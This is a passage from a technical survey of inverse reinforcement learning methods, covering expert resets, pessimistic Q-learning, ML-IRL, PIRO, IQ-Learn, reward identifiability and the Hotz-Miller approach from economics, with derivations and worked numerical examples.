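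Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER in 2023 on five simulated tasks. In three of them, a walker, a hopper and a two-legged "half-cheetah" had to run in the PyBullet simulator. The learner had 25 demonstrations, and the simulator mixed random actions into the learner's behavior but not into the demonstrations. The other two tasks were versions of antmaze-large, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a large maze. These used existing recordings and no added noise. Episodes could last 1,000 steps, so they did not try MMDP.

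Over 10 runs per task, FILTER did better than both behavioural cloning and a strengthened version of GAIL on four of the five tasks. The GAIL baseline was the same algorithm with $\alpha = 0$, so the comparison is a fair test of the resets. In the locomotion tasks, $\alpha = 0.5$ worked better than $\alpha = 1$, and gradually lowering $\alpha$ did not improve on $\alpha = 0.5$. Swamy and colleagues suspect that the learner has to practise accelerating from a standstill before it can match the expert's stride. In the mazes, $\alpha = 1$ was best, probably because the hard part there is finding the way. They suggest using a higher $\alpha$ when exploration is harder.

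The plots undercount the steps used by both FILTER and the GAIL baseline. They include only the 5,000 steps used to improve the policy in each round and leave out the four full episodes used to update the reward. Since an episode can last 1,000 steps, those four can add up to 4,000 more steps per round.

All these scores measure how well the policy performed. Swamy and colleagues did not check how close the learned reward came to the true one, and the main version of MMDP has no single reward to check, because the reward player chooses a new one for every step.

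### When nobody can reset the world

The main objection to expert resets is that they need a simulator. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot learning a backflip, where nobody can start the robot in mid-air. Learning from records of people's lives raises the same problem, because nobody can start a learner in the tenth year of someone's career.

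Ren and colleagues avoid resets by building on their point that the learner only has to do as well as the expert under each reward guess. They prove that doing so on average over the rounds is enough. Let $f_i$ and $\pi_i$ be the reward and the policy in round $i$ of $N$, and let $\bar\pi$ be the policy that picks one of the $\pi_i$ at random at the start of each episode. Then

$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\bar\pi, r) \;\le\; \max_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[J(\pi_E,f) - J(\pi_i,f)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[J(\pi_E,f_i) - J(\pi_i,f_i)\big] + T\,\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_f(N)}{N}.$$

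The first inequality holds because the maximum is over a set of rewards that includes the true reward $r$. The second holds because the reward player uses a no-regret rule, so its choices do nearly as well as the best fixed reward in hindsight. The term $\mathrm{Reg}_f(N)$ measures how far they fall short, and averaged over the rounds, it goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The remaining term is the learner's average shortfall against the expert. The argument never uses the best policy for each $f_i$, so the learner doesn't have to find it.

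Expert resets are one way to keep that shortfall small, and Ren and colleagues found others that start every episode from the usual starting point. Their HyPE algorithm (Hybrid Policy Emulation) fits Q-values to a mixture of the learner's and the expert's experience. Their second algorithm, HyPER, uses the same mixture to learn a model of the dynamics, then applies expert resets inside that model, which is possible even if the real system doesn't allow them.

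Their guarantees are weaker, and HyPE's requires, among other conditions, a family of Q-functions in which applying a Bellman update to any member gives another member. In simulated control tasks, however, both algorithms needed fewer interactions than FILTER, even though FILTER could use resets. They also did better than cloning, GAIL-style training and IQ-Learn, which learns only Q-values.

The relaxed requirement makes the reward less informative. The reward player only has to rate the expert above the learner's past policies, so the expert need not be optimal under the chosen reward. In Ren and colleagues' four-leaf tree, the expert's path is not optimal under any of the allowed rewards, although the learner can still learn to imitate it perfectly. Fully optimizing the reward from the last round could produce behaviour quite unlike the expert's.

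### Expert data in the learner's memory

The simplest way to mix the data needs only a few lines of code. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, Wu and Choudhury (2024) filled half of each sample with expert transitions. Using only expert transitions worked less well, probably because nothing then lowered the estimated value of actions the expert avoids.

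They also added a second change. To estimate the value of the next state, the usual algorithm takes an action from the learner's current policy, which may still be poor. On expert transitions, Wu and Choudhury knew what the expert did next, so they used both actions:

$$V(s') = \lambda \log\left( e^{Q(s',a_{\text{learner}})/\lambda} + e^{Q(s',a_{\text{expert}})/\lambda} \right).$$

This is the log-sum-exp of the soft Bellman equations applied to two actions, with $\lambda$ as the weight on entropy. If the expert's action has a much higher Q-value than the other action, the estimate is close to that Q-value, so a weak policy no longer keeps the value estimates low.

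The table gives the number of training rounds that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning needed to reach 70% of the expert's performance, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Original method | With expert data in the buffer | With the expert's next action as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| Half-cheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Walker | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 |

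Wu and Choudhury report speed-ups of 2.13 to 18 times from the two changes together. The buffer alone made training 1.5 times as fast on the hopper and about 1.9 times as fast on the walker and the ant, but it hardly helped on the half-cheetah. Each round took 5,000 steps for training the policy and 10,000 for updating the reward, so even 7 rounds take about 100,000 steps.

### Pessimism about the unfamiliar

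The learner still has to explore even with expert data in its buffer. In the tree, it can learn from these data that left is good, but it may still have to try the right-hand branches to find out that they are worse. Wu and colleagues removed this step by making the Q-values pessimistic, which means giving a low value to any action the data don't cover.

Algorithms for offline reinforcement learning already do this, because a learner that cannot try actions in the environment has to treat those missing from its data with caution. If rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$, the lowest possible total is $-1/(1-\gamma)$, or $-10$ for a discount of 0.9. In the tree, a pessimistic algorithm assigns about this value to turning right wherever the data show only left turns, so the learner goes left without searching. Wu and colleagues run such an algorithm as the inner loop. After each round, they let the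 policy act in the environment, use the new episodes to update the reward, and add those episodes to the data. The data then include the learner's own mistakes, so it can learn to recover from them.

They tried four pessimistic algorithms on four locomotion tasks and counted the rounds until the learner held 90% of the expert's performance for five rounds in a row. They compared these with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, with expert data in its buffer. The pessimistic algorithms were faster in 14 of the 16 combinations of algorithm and task. On the walker, soft actor-critic took 597 rounds, conservative Q-learning took 107, and implicit Q-learning took 6. Both exceptions were on the half-cheetah, where soft actor-critic took 92 rounds and two of the pessimistic algorithms took 150 and 180. Each figure is an average of only three or four runs. Soft actor-critic also used the same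 learning rate on every task, while the other algorithms' rates varied by task, which may explain part of the difference.

The clearest evidence comes from a small U-shaped ant maze, where conservative Q-learning reached 97% of the expert's performance, behavioural cloning 74%, and soft actor-critic with expert data 21%. On the half-cheetah with 1% of actions replaced at random, cloning reached 78%, but soft actor-critic matched the expert and conservative Q-learning slightly exceeded it. Pessimism seems to matter most where the reward is hard to find.

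Wu and colleagues had not yet tried their method on real robots. Ren and colleagues also tested theirs in simulators, as did Wu and Choudhury. There is therefore still only indirect evidence that these methods work where resets are impossible. All of them also need an environment in which the learner can act, so they do not help when all we have is a record of a person's past choices.

### Learners that cannot copy the expert

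All the guarantees so far assume that some policy available to the learner behaves exactly like the expert. This assumption often fails. A human driver may notice things that a car's sensors miss, and a robot's joints do not bend like a person's. Expert resets might then train the learner from states it could never reach, and pessimism might restrict it to a path it cannot follow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method.

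Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, ask when resets still work. Resets may fail without further conditions. Using a result by Jia and colleagues, the researchers point to problems of horizon $T$ in which any method needs on the order of $2^T$ trials or queries, even if the simulator can start anywhere and the learner can ask for the expert's exact Q-value in any state.

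The condition they propose is called reward-agnostic policy completeness. It uses the advantage $A^{\pi}_r(s,a) = Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) - V^{\pi}_r(s)$, which is how much better action $a$ is than what the policy $\pi$ does on average in state $s$, under the reward $r$. The completeness error is

$$\epsilon_\Pi = \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\; r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\big[\max_a A^{\pi}_r(s,a)\big] - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E,\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A^{\pi}_r(s,a)\big] \Big\},$$

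where $\rho_E$ is the distribution of the expert's states, $\Pi$ the set of policies the learner can carry out and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of allowed rewards. The left-hand term is the largest one-step improvement that anyone could make on the current policy. The right-hand term is the largest improvement within the learner's abilities. A small $\epsilon_\Pi$ means that the learner can always make nearly the best available improvement, whatever its current policy and whatever the reward guess. It does not have to do so by taking the expert's action.

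With unlimited demonstrations, the average policy after $n$ rounds then satisfies

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\bar\pi) \le T\,\epsilon_\Pi + T^2\epsilon + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}.$$

More rounds shrink the last term, and more careful policy training shrinks $\epsilon$ in the middle one. No amount of training reduces $T\epsilon_\Pi$, which comes from the mismatch between learner and expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues treat $\epsilon_\Pi$ as a constant, so the loss grows linearly with the horizon, not quadratically. But rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than $T$, and the guarantee is useful only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ is well below 1. It is hard to check whether $\epsilon_\Pi$ is that small for a real robot, because its definition takes the worst case over every policy and every reward.

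Their experiments test where to start the learner if the expert's states are a poor choice. They compared cloning, ordinary training and FILTER with GUITAR, their own algorithm, which can start the learner from any collection of states. The additional states may come from recordings of a policy worse than the expert's. GUITAR uses these only as starting points, not to learn the reward, because the learned reward would otherwise favour mediocre behaviour.

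- **A blocked maze.** The expert walked the usual way around a U-shaped maze, but a block forced the learner to take another route. GUITAR, starting from states that a different policy had visited on a route open to the learner, was the only method with practice in the environment that solved the task. FILTER, starting from the expert's states, failed.
- **A forbidden area.** Espinosa-Dice and colleagues barred the learner from the lower half of the maze, as a safety rule might. Starting only from the expert's states in the permitted first hallway sped up learning.
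- **A different body.** The expert and the learner had limbs of different lengths and joints with different ranges, so the learner could not start in the expert's states at all, and FILTER was impossible. Starts taken from a good policy for the learner's own body made training faster than ordinary starts.

The choice of starting states mattered even when the learner could copy the expert. In antmaze-large, the learner did about as well starting from states in the expert's short recordings as from states in all the recordings, but it failed when it started from states in the long ones. The short recordings stayed closer to the goals.

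Good starting states are therefore states that a successful policy *for this learner* would pass through. The expert's states are a convenient substitute when the expert and the learner are alike. When they differ, someone has to supply recordings of a reasonably good policy that the learner could carry out, and for a new robot these may be as hard to get as the demonstrations.

The mismatch can also distort the reward. The reward player picks out whatever separates the expert from the learner, and if the learner's legs are too short, its stride will always differ from the expert's. The final reward may then favour long strides because the learner cannot take them, even if the expert was only trying to reach the goal.

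## Merging the reward loop and the policy loop

Expert resets and pessimistic Q-values shorten each inner loop, but the learner still trains a policy for every new reward guess. Methods that merge the loops avoid this. They either revise the reward after a single policy improvement step or search over Q-values alone.

### A small step for each side

In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues look for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely:

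$$\max_\theta \; L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the softmax policy for the reward $r_\theta$, so evaluating $L$ exactly requires running a full inner loop for every $\theta$. The ML-IRL algorithm instead uses a policy that is only partly up to date. Each round has four steps.

1. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the current reward. These are the totals from following this policy, not the best one.
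2. Take the softmax of those Q-values as the new policy.
3. Run the new policy for one episode, and draw one episode from the demonstrations.
4. Adjust the reward as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but from these two episodes alone. For a neural network, the gradient of the reward takes the place of the features.

On large problems, a few updates of soft actor-critic replace the first two steps.

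The danger is that step 4 compares the expert with a policy that hasn't caught up with the reward. Let $e_k$ be the largest gap, in round $k$, between the current policy's Q-values and those of the best policy for the current reward. Zeng and colleagues prove that

$$e_k \le \gamma\, e_{k-1} + 2L_q \,\lVert\theta_k - \theta_{k-1}\rVert,$$

where $L_q$ measures how fast the best Q-values move when $\theta$ moves. The policy step shrinks the old gap and the reward step opens a new one. If every reward step has length $d$, the gap settles at no more than $2L_q d/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\,L_q d$ for a discount of 0.9 and $200\,L_q d$ for 0.99. Small reward steps therefore keep the policy close behind, though patient agents need much smaller ones.

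With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds, the average squared gradient of $L$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. The proof assumes exact Q-values in step 1 and a smooth reward function. Under these assumptions, the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but when the reward is a neural network, that point may not give the best reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, Zeng and colleagues show that $L$ is concave, so any such point is a global maximum.

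That last claim holds for the expert's true distribution of behaviour, and a finite record is a different matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the negative log-likelihood of an episode into two parts. One is the loss from the game between policy and reward. The other adds up luck, meaning how much better each next state turned out than the average for that action:

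$$\sum_t \Big( V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big] \Big).$$

Luck averages to zero over infinitely many episodes and is always zero when the dynamics are deterministic. In a finite record of a random environment, it leaves a remainder that can make the likelihood problem nonconvex even when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The game's loss stays convex. The reward step in ML-IRL follows the gradient of that loss, so the remainder affects the accuracy of the name "maximum likelihood" more than it affects the algorithm.

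Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on five simulated locomotion tasks, using one demonstration per task. The version whose reward depends on both states and actions reached between 80% and 98% of the expert's score, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 13%. Its margin over f-IRL, an earlier single-loop method whose reward depends only on states, was small, and f-IRL did better on the half-cheetah. Their main advance over f-IRL is the proof, along with a reward that can depend on actions.

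### Limiting how far the reward moves

The guarantee for ML-IRL concerns an average over many rounds, and any single reward step can still make the fit worse. Chen, Zou and colleagues wanted the likelihood to rise at every step. Their theoretical procedure, Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO), starts from a simpler objective in which the old policy stays fixed while the reward changes:

$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) = J(\pi_E, r_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}, r_\theta).$$

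The second term includes the old policy's entropy bonus. This objective is too optimistic, because a learner could adapt to the new reward and narrow the gap to the expert. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the optimism:

$$\ell(\theta) \;\ge\; \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) - C \max_{s,a} \big| r_\theta(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a) \big|,$$

where $\ell$ is the true log-likelihood of the expert's behaviour. The two sides are equal at the old reward. A new reward that raises the right-hand side must therefore raise the likelihood too, which is the same logic that trust-region methods use to improve a policy under a known reward.

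$C$ is so large that the procedure, taken literally, never changes the reward. With two actions, a discount of 0.9 and rewards between $-1$ and $1$, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a $C$ of about 111,000. A reward change of maximum size $\epsilon$ can then raise $\ell_{\text{old}}$ by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $20\epsilon$, while the penalty is about $111{,}000\,\epsilon$. The penalty outweighs the gain in general, because $C$ is always larger than $2/(1-\gamma)$, so the right-hand side is highest at the old reward. The likelihood never falls, but only because the reward stays the same. Chen and colleagues do say that $C$ is often too large and makes the updates excessively small. The guarantee also assumes that the learner finds the exact best policy for each reward, which is the work that merging the loops was meant to avoid.

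The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), keeps the penalty on change but replaces the constant with an adaptive weight. It alternates several rounds of soft actor-critic with several gradient steps on the reward, and penalizes the change in reward on sampled states and actions. The weight increases for the next update if the reward has moved well beyond a target distance, and decreases if it has moved much less. With one round of soft actor-critic, one reward step and no penalty, PIRO reduces to the ordinary single-loop procedure.

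PIRO's stability therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the results are good. Chen and colleagues compared it with 12 other methods on five locomotion tasks and four robotics tasks, using a single demonstration for every task but one. PIRO had the highest average score on eight of the nine tasks. On the locomotion tasks, it reached at least 93% of the expert's score. In the largest ant maze, it scored 8.8, compared with 11.5 for the expert and 3.4 for the next-best method. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, it scored 254, compared with the expert's 1,062. Each iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, about the same as ML-IRL, while IQ-Learn took 7 to 57 seconds.

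Some of the competing methods' scores look suspiciously low, such as FILTER's below-zero score on the Ant task. Chen and colleagues kept each method's original settings but used the same batch sizes and numbers of training steps for all of them, which may not have suited every method.

The scores also measure the policy. The direct evidence about the reward comes from a 49-square grid, where the recovered reward closely followed the true reward, which was the negative distance to a target. In a lunar-lander game, a policy trained on PIRO's reward still usually landed the craft after the researchers added wind.

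### Searching for Q-values instead

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove the policy problem by a change of variable. They start from the game with an entropy bonus $H(\pi)$ for the learner and a penalty $\psi$ on the reward:

$$\max_r \min_\pi \; J(\pi_E,r) - J(\pi,r) - H(\pi) - \psi(r).$$

Instead of solving for the policy under each reward, they choose a table of Q-values first. The soft Bellman equations then supply the values $V_Q(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$ and the reward $r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s')]$. The best policy under this reward is $\exp(Q - V_Q)$, and its expected total, entropy included, is just $V_Q$ at the starting state. Putting both facts into the game leaves

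$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_Q(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_Q(s_0)\big] - \psi(r_Q).$$

The new objective has no inner minimum over policies. The method chooses a set of softmax Q-values, which solve some control problem, and then computes the reward that defines that problem. This excludes no rewards, because each reward corresponds to exactly one set of softmax Q-values. Garg and colleagues also prove that the objective is concave in $Q$ when $Q$ is stored as a table and the penalty is of the kinds they use.

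With a short list of actions, a training step goes as follows.

1. Draw transitions from the demonstrations and, if the learner can act in the environment, from its own past episodes.
2. Compute $V_Q$ at both ends of each transition, and from these the reward $Q(s,a) - \gamma V_Q(s')$.
3. Move the Q-values a small step up the gradient of the objective.

After training, a softmax of the Q-values gives the policy. Garg and colleagues added about 15 lines of code to a standard Q-learning program. They found that training on starting states alone overfits the term $V_Q(s_0)$, so they used an identity to rewrite it as a sum over whole episodes. Along any episode, the discounted sum of $V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ equals $V(s_0)$, because each later value is added once and subtracted once.

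The same identity reveals something less flattering. Kang applies it to the expert's own episodes and finds that the first two terms of the objective add up to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V_Q(s_t)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_Q(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is the objective of behavioural cloning. With unlimited data, the dynamics affect the answer only through the penalty $\psi$.

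The choice of penalty also determines how the method measures the distance between learner and expert. Garg and colleagues mostly penalize the square of the reward, which corresponds to the $\chi^2$ divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. When the dynamics are random, this has a side effect. A recording contains one next state per action, not the average over next states, and

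$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - \gamma V_Q(s'))^2\big] = r_Q(s,a)^2 + \gamma^2\, \mathrm{Var}\big(V_Q(s')\big).$$

The extra variance term depends on $Q$ and does not shrink with more data. Kang derives this bias for squared Bellman errors, but it also applies to a squared reward that the algorithm computes from single transitions. As a result, the penalty also reduces differences in value between possible next states.

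### Continuous actions, and two relatives

When actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a robot's joint, the sum inside $V_Q$ becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute. Garg and colleagues then train a second network as an explicit policy that approximates the softmax, and estimate the value by averaging $Q(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s)$ over the policy's actions. Training alternates between raising the objective over Q-values and moving the policy toward their softmax with a soft actor-critic update. This brings back two sets of updates, but the policy has a fixed target for any given $Q$, so the method still avoids a separate search for the best policy after each change to $Q$.

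ValueDICE, which preceded IQ-Learn, also learns a Q-like function and a policy. It reformulates the problem of matching the learner to the expert so that it can estimate the ratio between their distributions from recordings, without new episodes. Garg and colleagues say its policy update is still adversarial and its gradient estimate is biased. Kang cites a 2022 study by Li and colleagues that traced ValueDICE's advantage over a strong version of cloning to network design and regularization rather than to the matching. Chen and colleagues describe a later relative of IQ-Learn, least-squares inverse Q-learning (LS-IQ), as penalizing the size of the reward and giving a theoretical justification for the penalty.

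Papers differ on how well IQ-Learn imitates the expert. The table shows its score as a percentage of the expert's in three papers, always with one demonstration.

| Task | Garg and colleagues, 2021 | Zeng and colleagues, 2022 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| Half-cheetah | 100% | 82% | 31% |
| Walker | 97% | 74% | 55% |
| Ant | 93% | copied from 2021 | 61% |
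| Humanoid | 98% | copied from 2021 | 34% |

Zeng and colleagues found the training unstable and reported the original results where they could not match them. The experts and software also differed, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, the half-cheetah result suggests that the method is sensitive to settings. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, ML-IRL achieved between 87% and 101% of the expert's performance on the same five tasks.

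### The dynamics inside the Q-values

Swamy and colleagues object to any method that learns Q-values to find a reward. Q-values combine the reward with the dynamics, so such a method uses data and computation to learn the dynamics and then has to subtract them, which can add errors. They also doubt that these methods would give consistent rewards when the demonstrations come from environments with different dynamics.

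The exercise example shows how the inconsistency arises. Suppose the person's reward is 0 for resting, $-2.01$ for exercising when unfit and $-0.22$ for exercising when fit. This is one of many rewards that produce exercise on 20% of unfit days and 60% of fit days. A second person has the same reward, but exercise makes them fit only half the time and otherwise leaves them unfit. Under the softmax model, the second person exercises on 15% of unfit days and 51% of fit days. Exercising on an unfit day has a Q-value of 0.62 for the first person and $-0.34$ for the second.

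A method with an explicit reward can fit both records, provided it computes each person's policy with that person's dynamics. IQ-Learn, run on the pooled records, learns a single Q-value where it needs one for each person. The result is a compromise, and the reward recovered from it depends on which person's expected next-day value the analyst subtracts. The analyst could train a separate Q-value for each person and require both to imply the same reward, but the reward would then be an explicit unknown again.

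Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on dynamics prevents simple transfer, although the rewards they recovered on the hopper had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Zeng and colleagues tested transfer directly by learning rewards from one simulated ant and using them to train a "disabled" ant with different dynamics. Training on the true reward scored 320, compared with 188 for ML-IRL's reward, 156 for f-IRL's, 130 for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning's and $-1$ for IQ-Learn's. ML-IRL's reward depended only on states in this test, which suits transfer, and Zeng and colleagues had trouble training IQ-Learn even without transfer. But the gap is too large to dismiss on those grounds, and it agrees with the theory. A high correlation in the expert's environment doesn't guarantee that a reward will work in another one.

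Regularization resolves little of this. The penalty keeps the rewards small and leaves a single best set of Q-values, but it weights each state and action by how often the expert encounters it, which again depends on the dynamics. LS-IQ's penalty is better founded but still acts on a reward derived from Q-values. Garg and colleagues also offer a version that learns rewards for states only and needs no record of the expert's actions, but its reward is derived from Q-values too. For future work, they suggested fitting a separate reward model to the trained Q-values. That would make the reward explicit, but it would also require the second fitting step that Swamy and colleagues warn about.

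### Which reward comes out

Kang asks which reward each method would return with unlimited data. For IQ-Learn, the cloning part of the objective fixes only the differences between Q-values in the same state. In the exercise example, the Q-value of exercising must be 1.39 below that of resting when the person is unfit and 0.41 above it when the person is fit. Adding the same number to both Q-values in a state changes the reward through potential shaping but doesn't change the policy. Only the penalty determines which of these rewards IQ-Learn returns, and Kang counts this as a preference built into the method, not as identification of the true reward.

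A light penalty on squared rewards, applied to a record of typical days, gives these numbers:

| | Exercise, unfit | Rest, unfit | Exercise, fit | Rest, fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest squared reward | $-0.75$ | $0.35$ | $0.03$ | $-0.68$ |
| Resting has reward zero | $-2.01$ | $0$ | $-0.22$ | $0$ |

Both rows predict the same behaviour, so the demonstrations can't show which is correct. In the first row the person enjoys exercise more than rest on a fit day, and in the second they enjoy it less than rest but exercise for the sake of later days.

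An explicit reward does not remove the ambiguity by itself. The likelihood in ML-IRL depends on the reward only through the policy, so a flexible network for $r(s,a)$ can end up at any of the rewards that fit equally well, depending on where training starts. For the game with a weighted sum of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, but their measure of error ignores changes in the weights that leave behaviour unchanged.

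Restricting the form of the reward narrows the choice. ML-IRL and PIRO can both learn a reward that depends only on the state, and ML-IRL can then work from recorded states without actions. But the restriction has to be true of the person. In the exercise example, tomorrow's state depends only on today's action, so a reward for being fit would make exercise equally attractive every day. The best fit of this form has the person exercising a third of the time in every state, so it doesn't reproduce the difference between 20% and 60%.

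The methods therefore differ in what they can usefully return:

| Method | What it learns | What narrows the choice of reward | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL, PIRO | A reward and a policy | The form of the reward, such as states only | A reward to reuse under other dynamics, if the form is right |
| IQ-Learn, LS-IQ | Q-values, and a policy when actions are continuous | A penalty on the reward | A policy; the reward is tied to the original environment |
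| ValueDICE | A policy and a Q-like function | Nothing | A policy |

ML-IRL and PIRO both need an environment in which the learner can act. A 2023 version of ML-IRL works from recordings alone, but Kang notes that it learns a model of the dynamics and solves a full control problem inside each reward update, which brings back the nested loop.

Kang's preferred solution keeps the Q-values as the main unknown and assumes that the reward of one action in each state is known. For example, if resting has reward zero, the Bellman equation for resting determines the one number per state that the demonstrations leave open. A second function estimates the expected value of the next state, which the method subtracts from the Q-values to recover the remaining rewards without solving a control problem or modeling the dynamics. Any error in the assumed reward for resting carries over to the recovered rewards.

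## Estimating the policy first and computing the reward from it

If resting has reward zero, the exercising person's policy determines every other reward, and we can calculate those rewards without searching for a good policy. Economists developed calculations of this kind to remove an inner loop from their own methods, and have used them since 1993.

### Zurcher's buses

In a 1987 paper, Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance of the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided for each bus whether to keep the engine or replace it. An old engine costs more to run, but a replacement is expensive. Rust used the mileages at which Zurcher replaced engines to infer how he weighed these costs.

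Rust's method has the usual two loops. For each guess at the costs, the inner loop computes how often a manager with those costs would replace an engine at each mileage, and the outer loop adjusts the guess to make Zurcher's actual decisions more likely. Kang says this is the right approach statistically but is difficult to carry out. A grid of 100 mileages is easy to handle, but three state variables with 100 values each make a million grid points. The inner loop also needs the transition probabilities between those points.

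Zurcher's decisions reveal only the trade-off between the cost of replacing an engine and the cost of running it. In Kang's account, the analyst specifies the reward for replacing an engine in advance, but can still learn about the replacement cost. Suppose that cost is the same at every mileage. Setting the reward for replacement to zero adds the replacement cost to every reward, so the reward for keeping an engine becomes the replacement cost minus the running cost. If a brand-new engine has no running cost, the reward for keeping it equals the replacement cost, in units set by the spread of the random boosts.

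### Reading Q-values from choice frequencies

Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that the observed choice frequencies already contain most of what the inner loop computes. Under the softmax choice model, $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, so for any two actions $a$ and $b$

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b).$$

For the exercising person on an unfit day, the Q-value of exercising is therefore $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.386$ relative to that of resting. This leaves one unknown number per state, which a reference action with a known reward can supply. Economists often use "do nothing" or "keep things as they are", and the literature calls such an action an anchor. If resting has reward zero, its Q-value is simply the discounted value of the next day, and

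$$V(s) = -\log \pi(\text{rest} \mid s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \text{rest}\big].$$

This equation is linear because it involves no choice between actions. Its solution is the discounted total of $-\log \pi(\text{rest} \mid s)$ along a path on which the person rests every day. Simulating such paths gives an estimate of this total. Kang points out that the simulation needs estimated transition probabilities, and that errors in them build up over a number of steps proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

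In the exercise example, resting always leads to an unfit day, so $V(\text{unfit}) = 0.223 + 0.9\,V(\text{unfit})$, which gives $V(\text{unfit}) = 2.231$. Then $V(\text{fit}) = 0.916 + 0.9 \times 2.231 = 2.925$. Adding the log of each action's probability to the value of the current state gives the action's Q-value, and subtracting the discounted value of the next day gives its reward.

| | Unfit day | Fit day |
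|---|---|---|
| Value of the state | 2.231 | 2.925 |
| Q-value of resting | 2.008 | 2.008 |
| Q-value of exercising | 0.622 | 2.414 |
| Discounted value of the fit day that follows exercise | 2.632 | 2.632 |
| Reward for exercising | $-2.010$ | $-0.218$ |

We can check the result by putting the Q-values back into the softmax. On an unfit day the exponentials are 1.863 for exercising and 7.450 for resting, so the person exercises with probability $1.863/9.313 = 0.20$. On a fit day they are 11.176 and 7.450, which gives 0.60. The logarithms of the two sums are 2.231 and 2.925, the values in the first row. These numbers therefore solve the soft Bellman equations for this reward, and since the equations have only one solution, an inner loop would find the same policy.

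After discounting, a fit day is worth $0.9 \times (2.925 - 2.231) = 0.624$ more than an unfit one. The reward for exercising is the log-odds of exercising minus this amount, which is $-1.386 - 0.624$ on an unfit day and $0.405 - 0.624$ on a fit day. We can also compute 0.624 without an infinite sum, as $0.9 \times \log(0.8/0.4)$, because a single day of rest erases the difference between having exercised and having rested the day before. Replacing an engine similarly erases its mileage. Economists call this property finite dependence, and where it holds they can often avoid simulation.

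### Classifiers that contain a reward

In machine learning, Klein, Geist and colleagues came to a similar idea in 2012 with structured classification-based inverse reinforcement learning (SCIRL). Many classifiers score every possible label and choose the one with the highest score. When the labels are actions, the scores behave like Q-values. SCIRL makes each score a weighted sum of the feature totals that the expert collects after that action. Training the classifier then sets the reward's weights without solving any control problem.

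Their 2013 successor, cascaded supervised inverse reinforcement learning (CSI), works with any classifier that produces scores. It treats the scores as Q-values. For each recorded transition, it computes a reward by subtracting the discounted score of the expert's next action from the score of the current action, and it then fits a regression to these rewards. Both methods assume that the expert always takes the best action, so the demonstrations show only which action should have the highest score. The reward also depends on the gaps between the scores and on their level in each state, which depend on how the classifier was built.

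### The log policy as a reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* returns to the softmax model and begins with a reward that takes no calculation at all. Let

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

and suppose every state has value zero. The Q-values then equal the log probabilities. Their exponentials sum to one in every state, and the logarithm of one is zero, so the supposition was correct. The softmax of these Q-values is $\pi$ itself. The logarithm of the expert's policy is therefore a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly.

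This reward fits the person's behavior because it gives every state the same value, so an agent that considered only the immediate reward would act the same way as one that planned for years. The immediate reward already reflects whatever concern the person had for the future.

All the other rewards that fit follow from one line of algebra. Take any reward $r$ that produces $\pi$, with value $V$. Since $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ and $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$,

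$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

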